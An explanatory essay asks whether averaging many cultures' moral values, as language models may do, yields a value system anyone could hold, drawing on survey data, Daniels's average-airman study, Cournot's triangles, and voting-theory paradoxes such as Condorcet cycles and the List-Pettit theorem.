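# Does averaging many cultures' values yield a value system anyone could hold?

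## What it means to average traditions

Averaging traditions means combining the moral and social positions of several communities, question by question, into a single set. Social scientists do something like this whenever they report the mean answer for a country. The idea matters more now that companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on writing and judgments from a large part of the world and offer the same model to everyone who has a moral question. If such a model ends up in the middle of its sources, it may express values that no community has ever lived by. But "in the middle" has several meanings, and they give different answers even in very small examples.

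### Value profiles and where they come from

A value profile is a list of positions, one per question, that describes a person, a community or a model. Researchers mostly get them from one of two measurement traditions.

One is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies. Its teams interview a representative national sample in each, using a standard questionnaire on topics including religion, family, politics, work and tolerance. In one block of questions, respondents rate items such as divorce, euthanasia and accepting a bribe from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable" (reproduced in EMERGE, an online library of survey measures). An eighth wave started in January 2024, with plans to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). Researchers who compare models with people still tend to use the seventh wave, from 2017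 to 2022, as in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). That wave has data from 66 countries and regions, with over 1,000 respondents in each country (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, 2025).

The other comes from psychology. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later refined these into 19. A profile here records priorities, such as how much someone cares about security compared with everything else they care about. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 Americans rated how closely 57 short descriptions of people resembled them, and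 the researchers turned each person's ratings into 19 scores. They used real respondents to get combinations of priorities that actually occur, which seems sensible because an invented set of scores might not describe anyone.

Someone who averages sixty countries' profiles is usually averaging figures that are already averages. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) explains that the World Values Survey places each country on its cultural map by averaging the scores of the people in it. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), an early comparison of a model with survey respondents, also averaged answers within each country. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences in several countries and found that people in the same country differ a great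 deal in what they want. A national mean is therefore a poor stand-in for a tradition.

### Three communities and three questions

Suppose 100 people live in a region with three communities that disagree about who should look after the old. The Hill people rely on family, the River people on tax-funded care and the Coast people on neighbours. Each person rates three duties on the WVS scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable): that grown children must stay at home and care for their parents, that every household must pay a tax for public care, and that neighbours must take in old people who cannot cope alone. Everyone rates their own community's arrangement 10 and the other two 1.

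| | People | Children must stay | Households must pay | Neighbours must take them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 40 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| River | 35 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Coast | 25 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average profile | | 4.6 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Item-by-item majority | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most common profile | | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The **average profile**, or centroid, is the mean position on each question, calculated separately. On the duty of children, 60 people say "always wrong" and 40 say "always right", so the mean is (60 × 1 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 4.6. This is slightly on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint of 5.5, a lukewarm position that nobody in the region holds. Hill people and Coast people would both reject it, one group as too approving and the other as too disapproving.

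The **item-by-item majority** takes the most supported answer to each question separately. Majorities of 60, 65 and 75 people reject the three duties, so the result is 1, 1, 1. Together, these answers leave the old with nobody to look after them, which none of the 100 people wanted.

The **most common profile** is the complete list that the largest number of people share, in this case the Hill people's. A real community already lives by this value system. However, 60 of the 100 people have no influence on the result.

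A **mixture** is a source that gives each community's values some proportion of the time, without blending them. Here it would give the full Hill profile 40% of the time, the River profile 35% and the Coast profile 25%. Each answer is somebody's actual view, and over many answers every group gets its share. But the mixture has no settled position, so someone who consults it twice may get opposite advice.

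A mixture also has to keep each community's answers together. Suppose the source draws a new community for each question. It will still answer "always right" about the duty of children 40% of the time, and the shares on the other two questions will also be correct. But it will reject all three duties in 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 29%, of its answer sheets, and only 45% of the sheets will match any of the three communities. A researcher who checked one question at a time would not notice the mismatch.

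Both kinds of mixture appear in research. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, grouped about 95,000 WVS respondents by their scores on the ten Schwartz values and found five broad types, the largest with 37.1% of respondents and the smallest with about 10.5%. Countries differ mainly in their proportions of each type, so each country is a mixture of whole profiles. Liu and colleagues suggest "the average human opinion distribution" as the ideal goal for a model. This distribution keeps the share of people behind each answer, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40 instead of being averaged into a single profile. But it treats each question separately, so it doesn't show which answers belong together.

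Real answers are less tidy than those of the Hill and the Coast. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the raw counts for the United States in IHSN's *Justifiable* (2024), a page in an online catalogue of survey data, put 34.8% of respondents at "always" and 17.1% at "never". The mean is about 6.5, but only 4.5% chose 6 and 3.9% chose 7. Averaging two countries gives a similar result. The mean is about 8.0 in Andorra, from the counts in IHSN's *Justifiable* (2023), and about 3.4 in Singapore, from IHSN's *Justifiable*. The midpoint is 5.7, and only 6% of Andorrans and 2.4% of Singaporeans chose the nearest available answer, 6. Still, 16.6% of the Americans and 17.1% of the Singaporeans chose 5, so an average on a single question can land on a position that some people hold. A match should become less likely as questions are added, because a person then has to be near the mean on all of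 them at once.

### Three senses of coherence

Critics of averaged values often call them incoherent, and the word covers at least three different complaints.

**Logical consistency** means that the accepted statements can all be true together. The political scientist Philip Converse gives a standard example of inconsistency, which is wanting higher government spending, lower revenues and a healthier budget balance all at once (Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*). The majority profile of 1, 1, 1 is consistent, because rejecting all three duties involves no contradiction. But if all 100 people also accept a fourth statement, that somebody must look after every old person who needs it, and children, taxpayers and neighbours are the only candidates, then the majority's four answers contradict one another, even though each community's four answers are consistent.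 Voting theorists have studied contradictions of this kind at length.

The average profile is harder to judge, because a score of 4.6 is neither acceptance nor rejection. If every score below 5.5 counts as a "no", the average profile contains the same contradiction as the majority's. A defender could reply that the three scores represent partial duties, with families, the treasury and neighbours each providing some of the care. I think this reply is fair, and plenty of countries do combine these sources of care. But somebody would still have to design that arrangement and persuade people to live by it, because averaging the scores does neither.

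**Transitivity** requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out the usual case for it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A, which they had at the start. A person can hold all three preferences without contradicting themselves, so preferences can be logically consistent without being transitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. If each person scores every option, ranking the options by average score always gives a transitive order, because numbers are ordered transitively. Majority votes between pairs of options don't always produce a transitive order.

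**Fit between values** is the loosest of the three and probably what most people mean when they call a tradition coherent. On Laurence BonJour's account of coherence among beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* presents it, consistency is only a minimum. Coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections among beliefs, and falls when the beliefs split into groups with little connection to each other. Schwartz similarly arranges ten values in a circle, where neighbours, such as power and achievement, reinforce each other and opposites, such as achievement and benevolence, conflict. He reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In the invented region, each community's one duty makes its two refusals tolerable. The majority profile keeps the refusals but loses the duty, so its values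 fit together poorly even before anyone adds the statement that makes it contradictory.

In survey data, values that fit together show up as correlated answers. Converse used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Scores that compare models with people one question at a time miss this. Both *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) try to fill that gap. Williams and colleagues tested two ways of making a small model answer 193 World Values Survey questions like members of ten demographic groups. Versions trained on Reddit posts by members of each group came closer to the real spread of answers on individual questions. Telling the model whom to imitate did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, though neither method reproduced the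 human pattern.

Correlation is an imperfect measure of fit. Views that conflict can still correlate. Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to insist more on cutting taxes. Correlations between views are also often weak. Coppock and Green (2022) recall that Converse found only loose connections between ordinary people's answers on different policies, so it would be a mistake to demand a tighter fit from an averaged profile than most real people show. Nor can correlation show that the average profile lacks fit, because a regression line, the straight line that best predicts one answer from another, always passes through the two means. Someone who gave the mean answer to every question would therefore look entirely normal by this test. An argument that an average lacks fit has to show that its parts don't support one another, which takes more than a table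 of correlations.

Unfamiliar combinations aren't necessarily bad, either. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a celibate American sect with plain dress and communal property. They prized technology and invented a prototype of the washing machine, although visitors who knew the Amish expected them to distrust machines.

### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The text comes from many communities, and predicting how a sentence about divorce continues depends partly on who is likely to have written it. Liu and colleagues call the result a statistical prior over human opinions, roughly a record of which views are likely to appear in which contexts. At this stage the model can continue a sermon or a party manifesto with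 equal ease, which makes it look more like a mixture than an average. In the second stage, people compare possible answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. The people come from various countries and age groups and disagree with one another, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

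Williams and colleagues mention that many modern models collapse toward an "average human preference", though "average" may not be the right word. Suppose a model trained on the region's 100 people were asked many times whether grown children must stay at home. If it had learned the average profile, it would express mild disapproval every time. If it had learned the item-by-item majority, it would answer "never", and if it had learned the most common profile, it would answer "always". If it had learned a mixture, it would answer "always" in about 40% of conversations and "never" in the rest.

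### Four questions for the evidence

The claim that averaged values make a system nobody could hold thus contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Counting the people and communities whose values are close to the average would show whether anyone holds it. Finding none would not show that nobody could hold it, since every tradition was new once.

Whether the average is coherent can depend on which of the three senses is meant. The answer can also be different for the item-by-item majority, which critics tend to confuse with the average.

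Language models may not hold the average of their sources' values. A model could hold some other summary of those values, a position outside the range of all its sources, or nothing steady enough to count as a position. In any of these cases, we could learn little about models from findings about averages.

Would an averaged value system be stable, meaning that its stated values stay much the same under pressure from argument, repetition, emotion or circumstance? That depends partly on whether the values are coherent. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students and never pointed out the connections. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent. Thinking about the statements seems to have been enough to shift their answers. An incoherent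 set of values may therefore last only while nobody examines it closely, and a chatbot's users would examine its values constantly.

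## Evidence from measurement: averages that fit no one

Bodies are easier to measure than values, and in 1950 the US Air Force measured several thousand of them. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) used the results to count how many airmen were close to average on ten measurements at once. He found none, and people still cite him for the claim that the average person doesn't exist. A century earlier, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot had made the stronger objection that a set of averages can describe something that could not exist. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences for averaged values.

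### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, had data on 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten of the available measurements. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people spread around the mean, was 6.2 cm for height, so the average range was about 174 to 178 cm. Daniels admitted that any such cut-off is arbitrary. On most measurements, his range included roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the men, and it was usually at least as wide as a full clothing size.

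He then treated the measurements as hurdles and dropped everyone who fell outside the band at each step.

| Measurement | Men in the band on this measurement alone | Men left after this step | Men left if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
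| Trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

People usually tell the study as a story about cockpits. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeats a version from Rose's book *The End of Average*, in which badly fitting cockpits contributed to as many as seventeen crashes in one day. But Daniels chose his ten measurements because they were useful for designing clothes. He mentioned cockpits only to say that measurements suited to them would have given much the same result. Downey, in *Are You Normal?*, thinks cockpits were the real but unstated purpose. He may be right, though Daniels's use of clothing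 sizes as a yardstick suggests he had uniforms in mind. Pettys-Baker and colleagues also write that Daniels first removed the tallest and shortest 5% of the men, but he started with all 4,063.

The last column of the table is calculated by multiplication, assuming the measurements are unrelated. Of the 4,063 men, 1,023 (25.2%) had an average chest. If chest size had nothing to do with height, 25.2% of the 1,055 men of average height, or about 266, would also have an average chest. Of those, 82 would also have an average sleeve length. Daniels counted 302 men at the chest step and 143 at the sleeve step. By the tenth step the calculation leaves 0.01 men, so the Air Force would have needed about 354,000 airmen to expect one who was average on all ten measurements.

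The men lasted longer than this because body measurements are correlated. Downey (2023), in *How Correlated Are You?*, reports a correlation of about 0.75 between arm and leg length among men in a newer military survey, and 0.47 between arm length and chest circumference. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one measurement could be calculated from the other, and 0 would mean that knowing one didn't help predict the other.) Even at 0.75, if both lengths follow a bell curve, only about 34% of men with average arms also have average legs, compared with 24% if the two were unrelated. Correlation therefore slows the elimination, but would have to be far stronger to prevent it.

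The final count of zero was partly luck. Two men were left at the last measurement, and neither fell within the average range, though a quarter of the whole sample did. When Downey repeated the exercise with 4,086 men from the newer survey, the count fell from 949 to 244 to 87 and eventually to 3, 2 and 0. Pettys-Baker and colleagues used a slightly wider band and found 3 average people out of 6,068 in the same military data, but none among 2,391 civilians. At the military rate, a world of 7.9 billion people would contain about 3.9 million of them. (The paper's own figure, 387 million, has a misplaced decimal point.) Daniels wrote both that the average man doesn't exist and that he is very rare, but the evidence supports only the second claim.

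All three people who passed were men, although the sample included women. No woman was left after the sixth measurement, probably because men outnumbered women two to one, which skewed the average towards men. An average of communities of unequal size is skewed towards the largest in the same way.

Values are presumably more like personality than like sleeve length, and Downey also checked how many people have an average personality. Of 873,173 people who had completed an online test of five traits, such as extroversion and conscientiousness, only 926, about one in a thousand, were close to the average on all five. If the traits were unrelated, the number would have been about 515. A list of moral questions could easily run to hundreds, so even fewer people would probably be close to the average on all of them.

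Any other profile would have the same problem. On measurements like these, where most people are near the middle, more people should be close to the average than to any other profile. If Daniels had picked an airman at random and looked for others who resembled him on all ten measurements, he would usually have found even fewer. Neither of his last two men was average on every measurement. Daniels checked one of them on 100 measurements and found 62 in the middle 40% of the population, 29 below it and 9 above it. With enough questions, any value profile becomes rare, including a real person's.

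However, an average of values could fit people worse than this. People sometimes cluster around opposed positions, as the Hill, River and Coast people do, and then the middle may be the position that the fewest people hold. Surveys can measure how close real societies come to the world average.

### Cournot's right triangles

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who turned to social statistics, came up with the idea of the average man. In an 1835 book he proposed averaging people's physical and moral qualities and treating the result as the type of a nation. He also thought that someone with all the average qualities of an age would represent everything beautiful and good in it. Quetelet conceded that hardly anyone matches this type in every respect, so Daniels's result would probably not have troubled him.

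Cournot raised a different objection in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843). He said Quetelet had overlooked a simple problem, which is that means calculated separately may not be compatible with each other. His example was a right triangle whose sides vary. The mean lengths of the three sides generally don't form a right triangle.

Averaging the matching sides of two right triangles gives another right triangle only if one is a scaled copy of the other. For example, a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides of 12, 5 and 13 are both right triangles, because 9 + 16 = 25 and 144 + 25 = 169. Their average has sides of 7.5, 4.5 and 9. The squares of the two shorter sides add up to 56.25 + 20.25 = 76.5, but the square of the longest is 81. These sides still form a triangle, but its largest angle is about 94 degrees. Whenever the two triangles have different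 shapes, the averaged longest side is too long for a right angle.

Averaging does preserve the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, as Cournot noted. The mean angles here are 90, 52.1 and 37.9 degrees. This rule is linear, meaning that it only adds quantities, so if two lists each add up to 180, their average does too. The rule for the sides of a right triangle squares them first, and averaging doesn't preserve a relation between squares. The mean angles and the mean sides don't even belong to the same triangle. A triangle with these angles would have its two shorter sides in a ratio of 1.29 to 1, while the averaged sides have a ratio of 1.67 to 1.

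Cournot thought that measuring the organs of many animals of one species would probably also give mean sizes that didn't fit together, or that no animal could live with. He called Quetelet's average man "simply impossible", then added that at least nothing so far entitled anyone to think him possible. His argument supports only the more cautious claim, because the triangles prove that an average can be impossible, but showing that a particular average is impossible takes further evidence.

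Daniels could have found his average man by measuring more people, but no right triangle can have sides of 7.5, 4.5 and 9.

### When blends work

Averaging is safe when the workable systems form a convex set, meaning that every weighted average of two workable systems is also workable. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not an L-shape. The average of any number of points in a convex region also lies in the region, so Cournot's problem can't arise there.

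Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, built 2,000 versions of a computer model of a crab's nerve cell, choosing at random how strongly each of five electrical currents could flow. In 164 versions, the cell fired exactly one spike in each burst of activity, and the settings of those versions formed an L-shaped region. A cell built with the average of those settings fired three spikes per burst.

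Extra spikes required both the sodium current and one of the potassium currents to be fairly strong. A cell could therefore avoid them if either current was weak, and which one was weak varied from cell to cell. The average cell had enough of both currents to fire again. Of 500 further cells with settings in a region around the average, only 28% fired a single spike. The researchers saw no sign of this problem when they looked at each current separately, and had to plot the two together to see the L.

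Averaging did work for some groups of cells in this model. When the researchers averaged the cells that fired two spikes per burst, the result also fired two, and the same was true for larger numbers of spikes. Marder, who worked on the original study, stresses in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023) that means often do describe the individuals being averaged.

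She also describes how the nerve circuits of different crabs all look normal at 11°C but break down in different ways when the water gets hot enough. In computer models, few randomly chosen combinations of settings can cope with a wide range of temperatures. A blend might therefore lack the resilience of the systems that went into it, a failure that is harder to notice because the blend could still work well in ordinary conditions.

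### Whether values blend

Some moral questions resemble Cournot's angles. If one community gives 10% of its income to the poor and another gives 30%, a community that gives 20% can still balance its budget. Shared care for the old in the invented region could work like this too. Each community's three scores add up to 12, and so do those of the average profile (4.6 + 4.15 + 3.25), so if only the total amount of care matters, the average provides as much as any of the three communities. But if the old need one particular person who has to come when they call at night, the average profile doesn't give anyone that duty.

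Other values interact as the two currents do. Suppose one tradition imprisons thieves for ten years but demands such strong proof that only 1% of the people it convicts are innocent. Another imprisons thieves for one year but accepts weaker proof, so 10% of the people it convicts are innocent. Both traditions cause, on average, 0.1 years of wrongful imprisonment per conviction. If the average of the two has sentences of 5.5 years and 5.5% of the people it convicts are innocent, it causes about 0.3 years, three times as much as either. Its sentences and standard of proof both look moderate, so a critic who examined them separately would find nothing wrong.

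It is hard to know how many values are independent and how many depend on others. Positions on unrelated parts of life can probably be averaged without much trouble. Averaging is riskier when one position is tolerable only because of another, as weak proof is tolerable here only because sentences are lenient. Traditions whose values depend most closely on each other may therefore be the most dangerous to average, unless their values already fit together in much the same way.

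Survey data can't easily settle the matter. Golowasch and colleagues could build thousands of model cells, run them and see which ones failed. A survey only covers communities that exist, so if it finds none with values between those of two traditions, that may just mean nobody has tried living that way.

### The case for the average

An average that nobody holds involves no contradiction. Many laws are compromises that were nobody's first choice, and people live under them well enough. The average also has a mathematical advantage, since it minimises the total squared distance to everyone. In the invented region, that total is the sum of the squared gaps between a proposed common profile and each person's answer to each question.

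| Common profile | Total of squared gaps | Total of plain gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Average (4.6, 4.15, 3.25) | 5,306 | 1,179 |
| Item-by-item majority (1, 1, 1) | 8,100 | 900 |
| Hill profile (10, 1, 1) | 9,720 | 1,080 |

The average has the smallest total of squared gaps of any profile, because moving any one of its scores by *d* in either direction adds 100*d*² to the total. The average also avoids the largest losses for individuals. If the region adopted the Hill profile, every River and Coast person would be at a squared distance of 162 from the common values, whereas nobody's squared distance from the average is more than about 68.

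This defence relies heavily on the squaring, which makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Without squaring, the average comes last of the three. Squaring seems reasonable if people mind a small compromise only a little, but less so if they regard a half-measure as a betrayal. Quetelet himself thought that a political system halfway between two dominant ideas would always be defective, because both sides would reject it, and he preferred to build on whatever they had in common.

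Astronomers had another reason to use averages. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, explains that they treated each observation as a true value plus an error. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the mean of 100 observations is ten times as precise as a single one. Quetelet took this method from repeated observations of one object and applied it to observations of different people, whose differences are not errors in measuring a single true person. If someone measures the same 3-4-5 triangle a hundred times with a slightly unreliable ruler, the mean sides will be very close to 3, 4 and 5, but Cournot's objection applies when the triangles themselves differ.

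Someone who believes that all moral traditions are imperfect attempts to describe one moral truth could therefore treat their average as an estimate of it, if they also believe that the traditions make their mistakes independently. Armatte recalls that Thomas Bayes, in 1755, denied that using a poor instrument more often would remove its errors. Traditions have borrowed from each other for thousands of years, and if they all share a mistake, their average will contain it too.

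## Evidence from voting theory: majorities that contradict themselves

Cournot's triangles show that averages calculated separately may not fit together. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with majorities since the eighteenth century and can say more exactly when it occurs. Majority votes can produce contradictory results even when each voter's views are consistent. Taking the mean avoids this kind of contradiction but has other drawbacks.

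### Majorities that go in a circle

Now suppose the people of the invented region have second and third choices, as well as a favourite, for how to look after the old.

| | People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 40 | Family | Tax-funded care | Neighbours |
| River | 35 | Tax-funded care | Neighbours | Family |
| Coast | 25 | Neighbours | Family | Tax-funded care |

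Hill and Coast people prefer family care to tax-funded care, by 65 to 35. Hill and River people prefer tax-funded care to care by neighbours, by 75 to 25. River and Coast people prefer care by neighbours to family care, by 60 to 40. All 100 people have transitive preferences, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Whichever arrangement the region adopts, most people would rather have one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s. The paradox occurs whatever the sizes of the communities, as long as none of them contains half the people or more.

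*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour 1998) discusses a probable case of contradictory majorities in the US House of Representatives. In August 1846, members had to decide whether to give President Polk $2 million to negotiate a settlement with Mexico, and whether to add the Wilmot Proviso, which banned slavery in any land acquired. The political scientist William Riker later reconstructed what each group of members wanted. By his figures, members preferred the money with the ban to the money without it by 93 to 79, the money without the ban to doing nothing by about three to one, and doing nothing to the money with the ban by 107 to 65. The last majority combined Southern Democrats, who objected to the ban, with Northern Whigs, who opposed the war and wanted no appropriation.

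Cycles seem to be rare in large electorates. If people ranked three options at random, a large group would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, but only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests drawn from real ranked ballots contained one. Cycles are more common in small groups. In one collection of online polls, 17% of those with at least ten votes had a cycle, compared with 1.2% of those with at least 300. A few communities that each vote as a block are equivalent to a small group of voters, however many people belong to them.

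### Obedience and arranged marriage

Majorities can also contradict themselves about what is true or right. Suppose the region votes on three statements about the duties of grown children.

| | People | Elders are owed obedience | If so, an adult child must accept an arranged marriage | An adult child must accept an arranged marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| River | 35 | Yes | No | No |
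| Coast | 25 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | Yes (75) | Yes (65) | No (60) |

Each community's views are consistent. Hill people believe that elders are owed obedience and that an adult child must therefore marry as told. River people believe in obedience but think it doesn't extend to marriage. Coast people agree that a duty of obedience would extend to marriage, but they reject the duty. The majority positions, however, contradict each other. They are that elders are owed obedience, that this would oblige an adult child to marry as told, and that an adult child has no such obligation.

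The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the doctrinal paradox in courts with several judges. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews the standard example, in which a defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Two of three judges accept the first point and two accept the second, but only one accepts both. The court therefore finds the defendant liable if it votes on each point separately, but not liable if it votes directly on the verdict.

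The gap can be even wider. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points and therefore opposes the sacrifice, so all three oppose it even though each point has a two-to-one majority.

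According to List, majorities can contradict themselves whenever the questions include three or more statements that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. If the questions are logically unrelated, the majority's answers will not contradict each other. A survey that asks about divorce, bribery and euthanasia may therefore never reveal the problem, but anyone who wants to live by a set of values must work out what their principles imply about particular cases.

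### The theorems of List and Pettit and of Arrow

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of questions with at least two basic statements and a compound statement that links them, such as "both are true" or "if the first, then the second". It concerns rules that turn individual answers into collective ones, and imposes three conditions:

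- **Universal domain:** the rule must work for every possible combination of individual answers, provided each person's own answers are rational.
- **Anonymity:** everyone counts equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap their answer sheets.
- **Systematicity:** the collective answer to a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same standard applies to every statement.

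The collective answers must also be complete (for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). List and Pettit showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions.

A version of the proof works for the marriage example, in which each community has one vote. Exactly two communities accept that elders are owed obedience, two accept the "if so" statement, and two deny that an adult child must accept an arranged marriage. Under anonymity it doesn't matter which two communities support a position, and under systematicity it doesn't matter which position they support, so the rule must accept all three positions or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, including that elders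 are not owed obedience and that the "if so" statement is false. Those two also contradict each other, because in standard logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true.

For larger odd numbers of voters, List and Pettit add people in pairs, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three positions. For even numbers, they choose answers that give a statement and its negation equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

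Systematicity is the most debatable condition, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. Giving it up means no longer treating each question separately. Giving up anonymity instead doesn't help much. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showing that the only rules this allows are dictatorships, where one person's answers always become the group's.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved an older result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a transitive collective ranking. Suppose such a rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets these conditions. List explains that Arrow's theorem follows from the newer work if "family care is preferable to tax-funded care" counts as a statement that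 people can accept or reject. Condorcet's circle is then another case of majorities accepting statements that cannot all be true.

### Winning combinations that hardly anyone chose

Majority answers to several questions can be consistent with one another and still form a combination that nobody wants. Brams and colleagues call this the paradox of multiple elections, which occurs when people vote on each question separately and the combination of winning answers has the fewest supporters, or ties for the fewest.

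Their smallest example without ties has 13 voters and three yes-or-no proposals. One voter supports all three proposals, three voters each support a different pair, and the other nine support only one each, three for each proposal. Every proposal fails, 7 votes to 6. The result is "no" to everything, the only one of the eight possible combinations that no voter chose. The region got a similar result when it rejected all three duties to the old.

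With four proposals, the winning combination can even be the opposite of the most popular one. Suppose three voters reject all four proposals and eight others each reject just one, with two of the eight rejecting each proposal. Every proposal passes by 6 votes to 5, even though nobody voted for all four and the most common choice was to reject them all.

The best-known real example comes from California, where voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, on subjects including child care, health care and the environment. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that nobody had voted for the winning side in the county on all 28. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, a companion paper, explains that the researchers had no individual ballots from the rest of the state. Eleven propositions passed in the county, but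 several of those failed statewide, so the study doesn't show whether any Californian's votes matched the statewide outcome on every proposition.

Brams and colleagues point out that the finding is not surprising. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations of answers, and 1.8 million people can choose fewer than 1% of them. Almost any long list would have matched none of these voters, and the same is true of Daniels's airmen.

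Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence, because they allow only eight combinations. Majorities in Los Angeles County voted yes on the first, no on the second and yes on the third. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight, while 26% voted for all three measures and 25% voted against all three. About half the voters thus consistently supported or opposed environmental borrowing, and the county's combined result matched neither position. Even two questions can produce a combined result that few voters chose. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both.

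Ostrogorski's paradox is a related problem with political parties. If everyone votes for the party they agree with on most issues, the winning party may still hold the minority position on every issue.

### Why means stay coherent

Averaging avoids these contradictions if people's positions come in degrees. Suppose everyone in the region gives each statement about marriage a probability of being true, and everyone is certain, so "yes" is 100% and "no" is 0%. The average probabilities are 75% for the duty of obedience, 65% for the "if so" statement and 40% for the duty to accept an arranged marriage. One person could consistently hold all three. Someone who gave the Hill people a 40% chance of being right about everything, the River people 35% and the Coast people 25% would arrive at these numbers.

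The same reasoning applies to any set of coherent probabilities. The basic rules of probability are linear, like the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, so averaging preserves them. List notes that averaging meets the counterparts of all the conditions that yes-or-no rules cannot jointly meet. In 1981 Kevin McConway proved that, for sufficiently rich sets of statements, averaging is the only method that treats each statement separately, keeps the results coherent and preserves unanimous opinions. *Consensus in Motion (2025)* gives a similar result for a much larger class of question sets.

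Averages of values can be coherent too. Economists represent a person's values with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. To find the expected utility of a gamble, they multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. A rational person prefers the gamble with the higher total. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about societies in which everyone ranks gambles this way and agrees on the probabilities. Metschl explains in *Agents in Discord* that if society also ranks gambles this way, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, which is much like an average.

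### What means cost

Adding up utilities requires a common scale. Suppose each person in the region gives 2 points to their favourite way of looking after the old, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their third. (This is the Borda count, a voting rule that comes up again in the training of language models.) Tax-funded care gets 110 points, family 105 and neighbours 85, so there is no circle. But a utility function has no natural unit, and doubling all of a person's numbers doesn't change their choices. If the Coast people's scores were 4, 2 and 0, their preferences would be the same, but neighbours would win with 135 points, ahead of family with 130 and tax-funded care with 110.

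Arrow's theorem is so restrictive partly because it rules out such comparisons of strength between people. Giving everyone the same three scores avoids the choice of unit but breaks another of Arrow's conditions. If the neighbours option disappeared and people scored the remaining two 1 and 0, family would beat tax-funded care by 65 to 35, reversing their order. Ratings on a fixed scale, like the World Values Survey's 1 to 10, wouldn't change if an option disappeared. But they help only if a 7 from a Hill person means the same as a 7 from a Coast person.

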